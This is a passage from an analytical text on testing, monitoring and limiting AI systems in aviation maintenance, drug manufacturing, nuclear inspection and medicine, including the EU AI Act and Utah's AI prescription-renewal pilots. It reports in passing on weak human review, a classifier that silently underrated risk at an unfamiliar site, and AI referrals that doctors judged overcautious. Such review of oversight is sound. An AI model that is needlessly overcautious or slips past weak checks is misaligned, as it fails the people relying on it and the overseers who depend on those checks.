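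A very short viewing time shows that the approver can't have checked much. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a computer security system in which AI recommends actions, such as isolating a machine, and a person approves them. For every decision, the system logs the state of the network, the chosen action, the time and the software version, which would be very useful in an investigation. The median time from detection to human approval was 6.3 seconds, so in half of the cycles the approver had at most about six seconds to read the recommendation, consider the evidence and decide. The paper presents this as a sign of speed, but for a decision about a cracked blade it would be a reason to doubt the review.

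Long viewing times show much less. If a draft stayed open for four minutes, the mechanic may have read it carefully or may have gone to answer the phone. Opening the image is somewhat better evidence, since a mechanic who never opened it can't have compared it with the draft. But opening it doesn't prove that the mechanic looked at the right part. If managers set a minimum viewing time, some mechanics will leave the window open until it has passed.

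Viewing times are more useful for choosing which entries to recheck. Someone other than the mechanic could search the log each week for drafts signed within a few seconds or without opening the image, and for entries that later needed correction. A colleague would then compare those entries with the images, starting with engines that are due to fly.

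## Testing and monitoring: the evidence needed before and during use

Rechecking suspicious log entries finds errors only after they have reached the record. Before a company relies on its borescope assistant, it needs assurance, meaning evidence and argument that the system, together with the people who work with it, is safe enough for its intended use. The intended use is a written statement of the system's purpose, the data it will be used on, and the tasks people will do alongside it.

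### A claim about the whole arrangement

An airline needs a claim about the entries that end up in its records. A claim about one part of the system, such as "the image model finds 95% of nicks", is not enough. The airline might claim that, for compressor blades of one engine type and images from one camera model, fewer than 1 in 200 entries will name the wrong blade, provided a licensed mechanic compares each draft with its images. If the airline switches to another camera model or stops giving mechanics time to open the images, its old evidence no longer supports the claim.

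Each part of the arrangement needs its own test. The company can test the image model on blades with known damage, and the language model on notes for which someone has already worked out the correct report. It can plant errors to measure what share the mechanics catch. The permission limits are the easiest part to test because ordinary program code enforces them. A tester can log in with the assistant's service account and try to change an entry, close a task and sign a draft. This is better than asking the model to try, because if the model declines, the tester doesn't learn whether the system would have stopped it.

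The company then has to combine the results. Suppose the language model writes the wrong blade number in 3% of drafts, the rule check stops half of those, and the mechanics catch 60% of the rest. Of 1,000 drafts, 30 are wrong, 15 reach a mechanic and 6 enter the record. That is about 1 in 170, so the airline can't make its claim, even though no single figure looks alarming. The true rate could be higher, because the errors that get past the rule check may be the ones mechanics find hardest to see. A trial of the whole arrangement, from the borescope to the record, would show whether this is so.

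### What draft Annex 22 would require

PIC/S's *Annex 22*, the July 2025 draft of a new annex to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines, contains some of the most detailed proposed rules for this kind of testing. It covers AI models whose output directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity, but only if they are frozen and always give the same output for the same input. It therefore suits an image model much better than a language model.

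Suppose a drug maker wants an image model to find damaged glass vials. Under the draft, the company first describes the model's intended use, including every common and rare variation in the images it will receive. A process expert, someone who knows that manufacturing step well, is responsible for the description. Where it makes sense, the company divides the data into subgroups, such as by site, equipment, or type and severity of defect.

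The same kind of expert sets the acceptance criteria, which are the scores the model must reach. Someone has to approve them before testing begins. Otherwise, a company that has already seen a score of 88% could easily decide that 85% is enough.

The criteria must also be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. A company can't meet this requirement unless it knows how well its inspectors do now, and many companies probably don't. An average can also hide a decline. Suppose a test set has 20 cracked vials and 80 scratched ones:

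| | Cracks found | Scratches found | All defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 19 of 20 | 68 of 80 | 87% |
| Image model | 16 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 92% |

The model performs better on average, but it missed four cracks while the inspectors missed one. If cracks are the dangerous defect, the company should reject the model. The company would need different criteria for different subgroups here, which the draft allows.

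The test data must be independent, meaning that nobody has used it to develop or train the model. If the company splits one collection of images into training and test data, the developers must never have had access to the test part. The company should store that part behind access controls with an audit trail and keep no copies elsewhere. A physical object, such as a vial, that was photographed for the training data generally can't be used in the final test, even in a new photograph, because the model may recognise it. If a firm is too small to separate its staff, someone who might have seen the test data can help train the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

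Each test image also needs a correct label. The draft suggests having several experts verify the labels independently, or using validated equipment or laboratory tests. It advises against using test data made by generative AI. This is sensible because generated cracks may lack the features that make real cracks hard to see.

A model may also return "undecided" when its confidence is very low, and a person can then examine the vial. This is useful, but the company has to report how often it happens. Otherwise, the company could advertise 100% accuracy for a model that returns "undecided" on 40% of vials and judges the rest correctly. The company also has to test where to set the confidence threshold, because a confidence value isn't the probability of being right, as Baker Hughes warns borescope users.

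Under the draft, the system should record which features of an image led to each decision, for instance with a heat map, and someone should review those features before approving the test results. The review can reveal that a model has learned to recognise the tray that held the damaged vials instead of the damage.

None of this is binding yet. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, an article by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari. In February 2026 EMA, the EU's medicines agency, expected a final text by the end of the year. EMA was still considering the consultation results when it published *Good manufacturing practice*, its notice of an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Bhandari's article of 4 November 2026 still calls the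 annex a consultation draft, so the wording may change.

### Less testing in exchange for more review

Two clauses of the draft let a company test a model less if a human operator makes the final decision. Under clause 3.3, the description of the intended use must then include the operator's responsibility, and the company should monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the company should also keep records of the review. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model, a person may have to review or test every output.

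Bhandari calls this a trade and considers the human side harder, because most teams have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. The experiments on reviewers suggest that he is right. Suppose thorough testing shows that one model is wrong in 1% of cases, while a barely tested model could be wrong in as many as 10%. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors leaves errors in 0.4% of cases with the first model and up to 4% with the second. To cut a 10% error rate to 0.4%, the reviewer would have to catch 96% of the errors, and Biro's doctors caught about a third.

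The trade is more reasonable if the reviewer does the job independently. An inspector who examines every vial before seeing the model's answer doesn't depend on that answer, so a poor model does little harm. Used this way, the model also saves little work, though it may catch something the inspector missed.

A company could still use the trade to start cautiously, with a person reviewing every output while results accumulate. But it shouldn't later count every accepted output as correct. An operator's click on "accept" is much weaker evidence than the verified labels that PIC/S wants for test data, and any error the operator missed would be counted as a correct output.

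### How the nuclear industry qualifies inspection software

European nuclear plants have long required this kind of proof. Before a plant relies on a method for inspecting important components, it has the method qualified, meaning someone formally demonstrates that it can find the flaws it is meant to find. ENIQ, the European network for qualifying such inspections, extends this practice to trained models in *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021). Non-destructive testing means examining a part without damaging it, for instance with ultrasound. ENIQ wrote the document for nuclear plants but considers its principles usable for inspections elsewhere.

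What a plant has to qualify depends on the software's role:

| Role of the software | What needs qualification |
|---|---|
| Second reader, after a person has analysed everything | The model, because its results may influence the person |
| Gives alerts while a person analyses everything | The model, because its alerts do influence the person |
| Selects the areas that a person analyses | Detection and position, plus the type and size of flaws if the model reports them |
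| Analyses everything alone | Detection, position, type and size |

The first row conflicts with EPRI's 2025 guide, which calls only for user training when software is in a backup role. ENIQ concedes there is a case for this, since a person still does the full analysis, but doubts that the two readings will stay independent in practice. The mammography experiments support ENIQ's doubt, because radiologists missed more cancers when the software had marked nothing. EPRI's lighter approach seems safe enough if analysts must record their findings before seeing the software's results, and much less safe otherwise.

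Qualification has two parts. The first is a technical justification, a document that collects the evidence and reasoning for the method. For a conventional method, much of the reasoning comes from physics. If ultrasound can detect a small crack at the worst angle, it should also detect a larger crack at a better angle, so a few difficult test flaws can represent many easier ones.

This reasoning doesn't carry over well to a trained model, which can miss a large, obvious crack that resembles nothing in its training data. ENIQ therefore expects the justification to depend more on experiments. The justification should describe the algorithm, how it might fail, the training data, and the statistical uncertainty of the results. ENIQ also suggests treating flaw types that were rare in the training data as worst cases, even if a human inspector would detect them easily.

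The second part is a practical trial. Plants normally run an open trial to test the procedure and a blind one to test the inspector. For trained models, ENIQ recommends a single blind trial on data the model hasn't been given before. The trial may include flaws below the target size to show how much margin the model has. The pass mark could be detecting 100% of the flaws at or above that size. ENIQ also allows qualification without a new trial, such as when the model has already been used in a similar setting and the plant can show the data hasn't changed.

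The software must stay frozen during and after qualification. ENIQ describes a way to keep improving it, although its guidance does not cover learning schemes of this kind. A second copy learns from new inspection data, but nobody may use its results in an inspection until that copy has been qualified as the next version.

ENIQ compares the model with a fixed detection target, whereas PIC/S compares it with the process it replaces. A company should require the model to meet both standards, because a model could reach ENIQ's target and still do worse than a plant's best analysts. It could also match the existing process and be nearly useless, if that process is as poor as the one at Palisades, where analysts misread the signal from a growing crack for years.

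Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, has also published a guidance note on AI in non-destructive examination. The note recommends practices for developing, validating, deploying and governing such systems, in shipping and other industries. It is advisory and leaves existing certification and qualification requirements in force. Lloyd's Register says qualified people and organisations remain responsible for inspection outcomes. ENIQ, however, says that when a person analyses only the areas a model has selected, the model takes over responsibility for the rest. The two statements are compatible if ENIQ means the task of finding flaws and Lloyd's Register means being answerable for the result. ENIQ's meaning implies testing whether the model misses flaws in the areas it doesn't select, since nobody else will look at them.

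### How many test defects are enough

A common target in inspection is to show with 95% confidence that a system detects at least 90% of defects. The smallest test that can show this has 29 defects, and the system must find them all.

A system with a true detection rate of exactly 90% isn't good enough. If each defect is an independent trial, its chance of finding all 29 is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, and a worse system's chance is smaller. An inadequate system will therefore pass less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means here. With 28 defects, the chance would be 5.2%, just over the 5% limit.

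| Detection rate to support, at 95% confidence | Defects needed if the system misses none | Defects needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Raising the claimed detection rate from 90% to 99% takes about ten times as many defects, because misses are ten times rarer. These numbers apply to each claim separately. If an airline wants to claim 90% detection for nicks, cracks, dents, erosion and burns individually, it needs at least 29 examples of each, or 145 in total. If it tests 29 defects of mixed kinds, it can claim only that the software finds 90% of defects in that mixture.

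A small test can also fail a good system. A system with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 defects in a test. Its developer will be tempted to try again, but repeated attempts also give weaker systems more chances to pass. A system with a true rate of 90% has about a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even with fresh defects each time. This is a good reason for the rule in draft Annex 22 that companies should record how many times they have used their test data.

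The calculation assumes that the test defects resemble those the system will meet in service. If a laboratory cuts 29 neat notches into clean blades and the software finds them all, the airline has learned little about whether it will find ragged nicks on dirty blades. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Twenty-nine pictures of one nick are closer to a single trial than to 29, because whatever makes the nick easy to see helps in every picture. Finally, the calculation assumes that all the defects are equally hard to find. If most of them are large, the software can pass while missing nearly all the small ones, so the test should use defects close to the smallest size that matters.

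A perfect score on defects also gives no information about false alarms, because software that flagged every image would find all 299 defects. The test therefore needs plenty of undamaged blades, in the same lighting and with the same dirt.

### Why free text is harder to test

A draft report can go wrong in many more ways than an image model, which either marks the nick or misses it. The draft might name the wrong blade, omit the mechanic's doubts or make a growing crack sound stable. There are also many good ways to describe the same nick, so a program can't grade the draft just by comparing it with a reference answer. People have to grade it, and they often disagree about what counts as an error.

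The same arithmetic applies, with each draft counted as one trial. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 drafts contain a serious error, the company needs 299 drafts without one. At ten minutes per draft, grading them takes about 50 hours. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 do, it needs 2,995 drafts without a serious error, which take about 500 hours to grade. Reviewers miss some errors, so finding none in these samples gives less than 95% confidence.

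Because a language model's output varies, one good draft from a set of notes doesn't guarantee that the next will be good. Running the same notes ten times helps to show this variation, but it doesn't replace testing on notes from ten different engines. The range of possible notes is also much harder to describe than the range of borescope images, because mechanics abbreviate, misspell, change their minds mid-sentence and paste in old notes about other blades.

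If a company keeps important facts in separate fields, a program can check thousands of them in a few seconds. People then have to grade only the remaining description, using a written list of serious errors. The tests should include difficult cases, such as an engine history with a misleading note, or a form with a missing measurement that the assistant should leave blank.

Regulators haven't settled how much evidence is enough. In its workshop notice, EMA asks experts what validation data, stress tests and failure analyses would show that safeguards around generative AI are reliable. It also asks whether those safeguards would stay effective after the model changes.

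### A site with no high-risk deviations

A system that has passed its tests can still fail when someone uses it in a new place. In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari describes an AI tool that a European drug company built to classify deviations, which are departures from its manufacturing procedures. The person reporting an incident described it and answered a few questions, and the tool then proposed a risk level and corrective actions. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all.

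When Bhandari and his client compared results by site during a periodic review, they found that one site's deviations had always been rated medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. According to Bhandari, the model rated an incident low, or medium at most, when familiar words such as "sterile" were missing. Some of the incidents should have been rated high risk. The company then revised its rules to require a formal change and an assessment before the tool is used at a site whose data it wasn't trained on.

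This is one consultant's account, which nobody appears to have verified. Bhandari doesn't name the company or say how many deviations the tool got wrong. His explanation of the scores is plausible, but he doesn't describe the analysis behind it. Still, such a failure would be easy to produce, and a careful reviewer could miss it, because a low score for a single packaging incident is often correct.

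The pattern appears only across many results. Suppose 20% of a company's deviations are normally high risk. A site with 5 deviations would have none at high risk about a third of the time by chance. With 14 deviations, the chance of having none at high risk is below 5%, and with 40 it is about 1 in 7,500. A packaging site may really have fewer high-risk deviations, so the pattern is only a reason to investigate. The company could then have an expert classify the site's last 40 deviations without seeing the tool's answers.

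The case also shows that a company cannot rely on a rise in false alarms as an early warning of unfamiliar data. ENIQ expects such data to raise the false alarm rate before anyone notices missed flaws, because most data is free of flaws and so gives more chances for false alarms than for misses. In the invented inspection of 10,000 images, with 10 defects, a rise in the false alarm rate from 10% to 15% would add about 500 flags, which a mechanic would probably notice. A fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85% would add one missed defect per inspection. But Bhandari's classifier flagged less often on unfamiliar data. A company should therefore investigate an unexplained fall in the number of flags as promptly as a rise, and compare sites, engine types and cameras separately. For a new site, comparing the incoming data with the written intended use would be quicker than waiting for a trend.

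### Changes to the system and reasons to stop

Change control means that nobody alters a tested system until someone has assessed and documented the effect. Under draft Annex 22, it covers the model, the system around it, the process in which people use it, and the physical objects in its images. The company must decide whether each change requires a retest and justify any decision not to run one. For the borescope assistant, such changes would include a new version of the language model, different instructions, another camera and a new blade coating. The engineers who approve the coating may not know that an image model depends on the blade's appearance, so their approval form should include a question about image models.

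Vendor updates are a particular problem because a vendor may replace a model hosted on the vendor's computers without the customer noticing. The contract should fix the version and require notice of any change. The company can also run the same small set of test cases every morning. Any difference in a frozen image model's output means something has changed, but a language model's wording may vary anyway, so the company has to check its output for changes in the facts.

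After a major update, the company needs to test the assistant on some new cases as well as the old ones, particularly if the developers have seen which cases the last version failed. They may have fixed those cases and little else. The company should also remeasure how often its mechanics catch the assistant's errors, in case they trust the new version more.

The company should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the assistant. Once a hangar depends on the software and an aircraft is waiting, every problem will look small enough to tolerate. Reasonable conditions would be:

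- a serious error in the official record that came from the assistant and that nobody can yet explain
- a successful write to a part of the record that should have been out of reach
- a version of the model that the company hasn't tested
- a share of flagged images, or of high-severity codes, outside the range seen in testing
- a catch rate below the one that the safety argument assumes
- a gap in the log.

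Any mechanic should be able to stop the assistant, but only a named person who has seen the evidence should restart it. Stopping it doesn't correct the entries it helped to write, so someone has to search the log for the affected version's drafts and recheck them. The company also needs enough people who can do the inspection and write the report without the assistant. Without them, stopping the assistant would ground the fleet, so managers would probably ignore the stop conditions.

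### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory, though for fewer of these assistants than one might expect. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. For example, software that marks suspected cancers on mammograms will usually be high-risk because it is a medical device. Software that only transcribes a consultation may not be a medical device. The boundary is still uncertain. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the European Commission has consulted on guidelines for classifying systems. In response, the trade association MedTech Europe warned of legal uncertainty for medical devices that combine fixed rules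 with AI.

The second way is through the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes critical infrastructure, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The infrastructure entry covers safety components in the supply of electricity, so software that screens reactor-head data could well qualify. Drug manufacturing is on neither list, so Annex 22 will probably matter more to drug makers.

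The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined the term "safety component" in July 2026. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that deals only with non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or quality control doesn't qualify. An assistant that corrects spelling clearly doesn't qualify. One that drafts findings is harder to classify, since a vendor can sell it as user assistance even though a wrong blade number may leave a cracked blade in service. Under the regulation, software whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component even if the vendor calls it a convenience.

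Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to high-risk AI in products under EU aviation law. The Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components, and the July regulation extended this duty to more parts of aviation law. A borescope assistant that stays in the hangar isn't obviously a component of the aircraft, so it may not be high-risk. Its owner would still have to help staff understand AI, but the amended Act doesn't require any particular level of knowledge. For now, airlines face much firmer requirements for human checking under the maintenance rules, which make certifying staff verify the work.

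For high-risk systems, the main duties on human oversight are in Articles 14 and 26, which the July regulation left unchanged. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). The organisation must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. These conditions are sensible, but neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a company could appoint trained reviewers with full authority who still miss most of them. It would be reasonable to read "support" as including enough time to open the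 images, though the Act doesn't say so.

The duties for high-risk systems, including logging, apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. The Legal 500 points out that these dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't plan on another delay if the technical standards are late.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt from the Act until someone significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Ringhals began using its frozen model in 2025, so the Act might not apply to it for many years, even if it counts as high-risk. Ringhals must still follow nuclear qualification rules. A company without such rules would have a reason to avoid redesigning an old model, even when its own monitoring shows that a redesign is needed.

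## Whether a machine should ever decide alone

Testing might one day show that a human reviewer makes an assistant's results worse. Requiring review would then waste time and protect nobody, which raises the question of whether software should ever be allowed to decide by itself.

### The argument for autonomy

The best case against a permanent bar goes like this:

1. On some narrow tasks, software makes fewer serious errors than the people who do them now.
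2. Reviewers mostly agree with that software, and when they overrule it they are often wrong.
3. Review causes delay, and delay can do harm.
4. So on those tasks, compulsory review adds delay and error.

A simple example illustrates the second premise. Suppose software judges 1,000 blades and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer corrects 4 of the 10, but also changes 1% of the 990 correct answers, which is about 10. The record now contains about 16 errors instead of 10. In this example, review reduces errors only if the reviewer changes fewer than 4 correct answers.

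This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the 4 corrections are cracked blades that the software had passed, and the 10 new errors are sound blades that the reviewer rejected, most airlines would accept the trade. A company can also let reviewers overrule the software only when their decision is more cautious, so that they could ground a sound engine but could not put a cracked blade back into service. The second premise therefore has to cover which errors reviewers add as well as how many.

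The argument also assumes that the software will keep performing as it did in tests. The deviation classifier that never rated a packaging site's incidents as high risk shows how that assumption can fail. But people had approved all of its answers, so the example supports monitoring more than case-by-case review.

### Normal chest X-rays

Radiologists spend a lot of time on chest X-rays that show nothing wrong. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some of these by itself. If the software is highly confident that an X-ray is normal, it issues the report, and it leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist.

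Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested AI software on chest X-rays of 1,529 adults from Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists found an abnormality in 1,100 of them. The software referred 1,090 of those (99.1%) for review, whereas the hospitals' original reports identified about 72% of the abnormal X-rays.

This supports the first premise, although the comparison favors the software. An everyday report answers a particular doctor's question and may leave out a harmless old scar. The software also achieved its score by referring most of the normal X-rays as well as the abnormal ones. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or about 8% of the whole set.

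The software also cleared 10 abnormal X-rays, one of which had a critical finding. That means about 1 in 13 of the 130 X-rays that no radiologist would have seen was abnormal. The proportion is high because most of these patients had an abnormality. If only 10% had one, the same software would get about 1 in 280 of its "normal" reports wrong. A hospital can't judge such a system by its sensitivity alone, because the risk also depends on how common abnormalities are among its patients.

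Plesner and colleagues tested another product in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). With its sensitivity set to at least 98%, it could clear about a quarter to a half of the unremarkable X-rays. It missed no more critical findings than the radiologists did in their reports, but its mistakes were on average more serious for the patient. One likely reason is that radiologists know why the patient came in.

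Both studies used stored images, so neither tested what happens when radiologists stop looking at the X-rays. They make a reasonable case for autonomy on a small share of X-rays, but a poor one for letting the software diagnose disease.

### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a decision that takes effect much faster. Doctronic, a health technology company, has an AI system that renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract.

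The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) restricts the system to 192 drugs. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label.
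2. The software compares the photograph with the records of Surescripts, a prescription data network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a doctor.
3. It asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor.

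The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a doctor.

Human review of Doctronic's prescription renewals decreases in three phases. Doctors review the decisions for the first 250 patients before anything reaches a pharmacy. They review those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in each phase before the next begins. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company samples only 10% of cases in the second phase, which would be much less oversight than the agreement requires.

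### What the Utah results show

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results the state has published for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

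Doctronic's own doctors supplied these judgements. The state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare, which also describes the sample as small.

A higher figure, 97%, counts the cases in which at least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate. A second doctor read only the cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the second reading could only raise the score. If second doctors had also read the other 91 of every 100 cases, and had wanted more information in 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83 of every 100 cases.

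Agreement with the doctors is also weaker evidence than correctness. They judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, they might have approved the same mistaken renewal. Reviewers also tend to accept machine output, which could raise the agreement rate further.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early status update, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's own analyses rated the AI's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

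Even if the 250 renewals in the first phase caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 80, at 95% confidence. Later monitoring may not help much with rare errors. If 1 renewal in 500 is dangerous and the system issues 1,000 a month, a 10% sample would include a dangerous one about once every five months, and the reviewing doctor would still have to recognise it.

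Before launch, Doctronic reported that its treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug for a chronic condition. One of the company's founders called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The pilot's results come nowhere near supporting that claim. In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, so it had tested how often doctors agree with the AI but not how the AI performs without a doctor's review.

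### The dispute over the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That is a fair reason to continue the first phase, but not to start the second.

Utah's case for letting an AI renew prescriptions on its own rests largely on what happens without it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. It also notes that doctors often renew prescriptions from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone. About 22% of Utah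 adults have no primary care provider and may be unable to get a renewal without the AI.

This makes the third premise stronger in medicine than in aircraft maintenance, where waiting for a mechanic usually costs money but doesn't harm anyone's health. But the estimate of deaths includes those from not taking medication for any reason, including price and forgetfulness, and the pilot program has not yet shown how many missed doses it prevents.

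The office also conceded in the memorandum that a full medical record matters most in long-term illness, because a drug that was right last year may be wrong after a change in kidney function. It still recommended encouraging patients to share their records instead of requiring it, arguing that the drug list already excluded the drugs most sensitive to such changes. But the list had apparently not excluded all the drugs that needed a fuller record, since the office also proposed requiring current laboratory results for three anti-clotting drugs on the list and a blood test for a diuretic. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

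Courts also haven't yet decided who is liable for the AI's mistakes, law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). The agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic, and the company has malpractice insurance for the AI. But Doctronic's terms of service claimed it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for AI renewals.

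Mello also warns that a vendor can extend a system after it has won acceptance. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, and its co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Tuning may well reduce unnecessary referrals, but it also changes the system that the doctors reviewed. The company should repeat at least part of the first phase after any such change.

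Utah later dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, but it has since let another company's AI write new prescriptions. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla Health began offering AI-generated prescriptions in October for eight acne creams and gels, which are less risky than many of Doctronic's drugs. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, and review the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, on a weekly basis. They then check at least 10% each month. A doctor chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews.

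Each acne prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it. A pharmacist would conclude from the name that a clinician had made the decision, when in the later phases a clinician may never have seen the case. A record of an autonomous decision should name the software version and the organisation responsible for the decision.

Two other Utah pilots cover prescription refills and pelvic floor exercises. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the same gradual reduction in review for refills. Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, which is a better safeguard than reducing it automatically after a set number of patients.

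### Generative AI in critical drug manufacturing

The 2025 draft of Annex 22, proposed by European medicines regulators, doesn't cover generative AI, including language models, and says that "such models should not be used in critical GMP applications". These are good manufacturing practice (GMP) applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, companies may use language models for other work if qualified staff check that the output is suitable.

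Drapeau (2026) explains in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* why language models fit the draft's tests badly. A drug company can't prove that its test documents were absent from training data it has never seen. The model's probabilities are for which words come next and don't measure whether a statement is true. The draft also calls for explanations and change control, but a language model's explanation is only more generated text, and the vendor may update the model without notice.

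Drug makers, however, already control processes whose results vary, including biological tests and work done by employees. Drapeau notes that the industry qualifies people for particular jobs, monitors them and holds a named person responsible, and he proposes a similar approach for AI. A company would qualify a particular reviewer to use a particular version of a system for one defined task, and would retest if the reviewer, version or task changed. The test would include errors for the reviewer to catch, such as an invented reference.

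The comparison with employees is useful but incomplete, because one language model can repeat the same mistake at every factory that uses it, whereas different employees tend to make different mistakes. Drapeau's proposal also does not support letting the model decide alone, since he wants a qualified person to make the final decision.

His example of deviation reports shows the main weakness of a blanket exclusion. Finding and summarising similar past incidents for an investigator is much less risky than naming the cause of a new one, even if the same model does both. Read literally, the draft could also stop a company from using a language model to draft a drug specification, even if its quality unit checks every line. The FDA allows drafting with such a check, as the Purolea letter showed. A ban on language models making critical decisions would be easier to defend than a ban on all critical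 uses.

EMA said the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, and then held a workshop to collect expert evidence on safeguards. Experts presented their views in an open session on 30 June 2026, and the group drafting the annex reviewed those views in private on 1 July. EMA asked the experts how reliably safeguards can catch invented data and what should happen when the safeguards fail. It also asked whether some critical decisions are such that no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

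That last question leaves open the possibility that EMA will permit some critical uses and prohibit only a short list of decisions. EMA expected a report from the workshop. The annex was still a consultation draft in early November, so the exclusion is only a proposal, which EMA is reconsidering.

### Aviation's levels of AI

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, classifies AI by how much authority remains with the person using it. The 2024 edition of its concept paper on machine learning defines three levels, each divided in two. The examples below, which are not EASA's, place the borescope assistant's possible functions on that scale.

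| Level | Role of the software | Borescope example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person take in and analyse information | Draws a box around the nick |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Suggests "within limits" |
| 2A | Acts under a person's direction | Creates an entry after the mechanic confirms it |
| 2B | Decides and acts while a person supervises | Sets inspection dates unless the mechanic objects |
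| 3A | Decides and acts, and a person steps in when alerted | Clears most images and refers the doubtful ones |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Releases the engine to service |

One product can have functions at several levels. The assistant described so far stays at levels 1 and 2A. Screening out images is closer to 3A, even if the vendor sells it as assistance, because nobody supervises the decisions to hide them. A company should therefore classify each function separately instead of giving the whole product the level of its lowest-level function.

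In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, for public comment. It is EASA's first proposal for turning this work into regulatory guidance. The proposal sets out how to show that an AI system is trustworthy, including how to test it and how people should work with it. It covers levels 1 and 2, for models trained by supervised or unsupervised learning, and leaves greater autonomy for later. An airline can't use this proposal to get a level 3 system approved, though EASA has not ruled out level 3 permanently.

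### Conditions for acting alone

The X-ray software and the Utah pilots suggest six conditions for removing case-by-case review:

- The task is narrow enough to write down, such as a list of eight creams.
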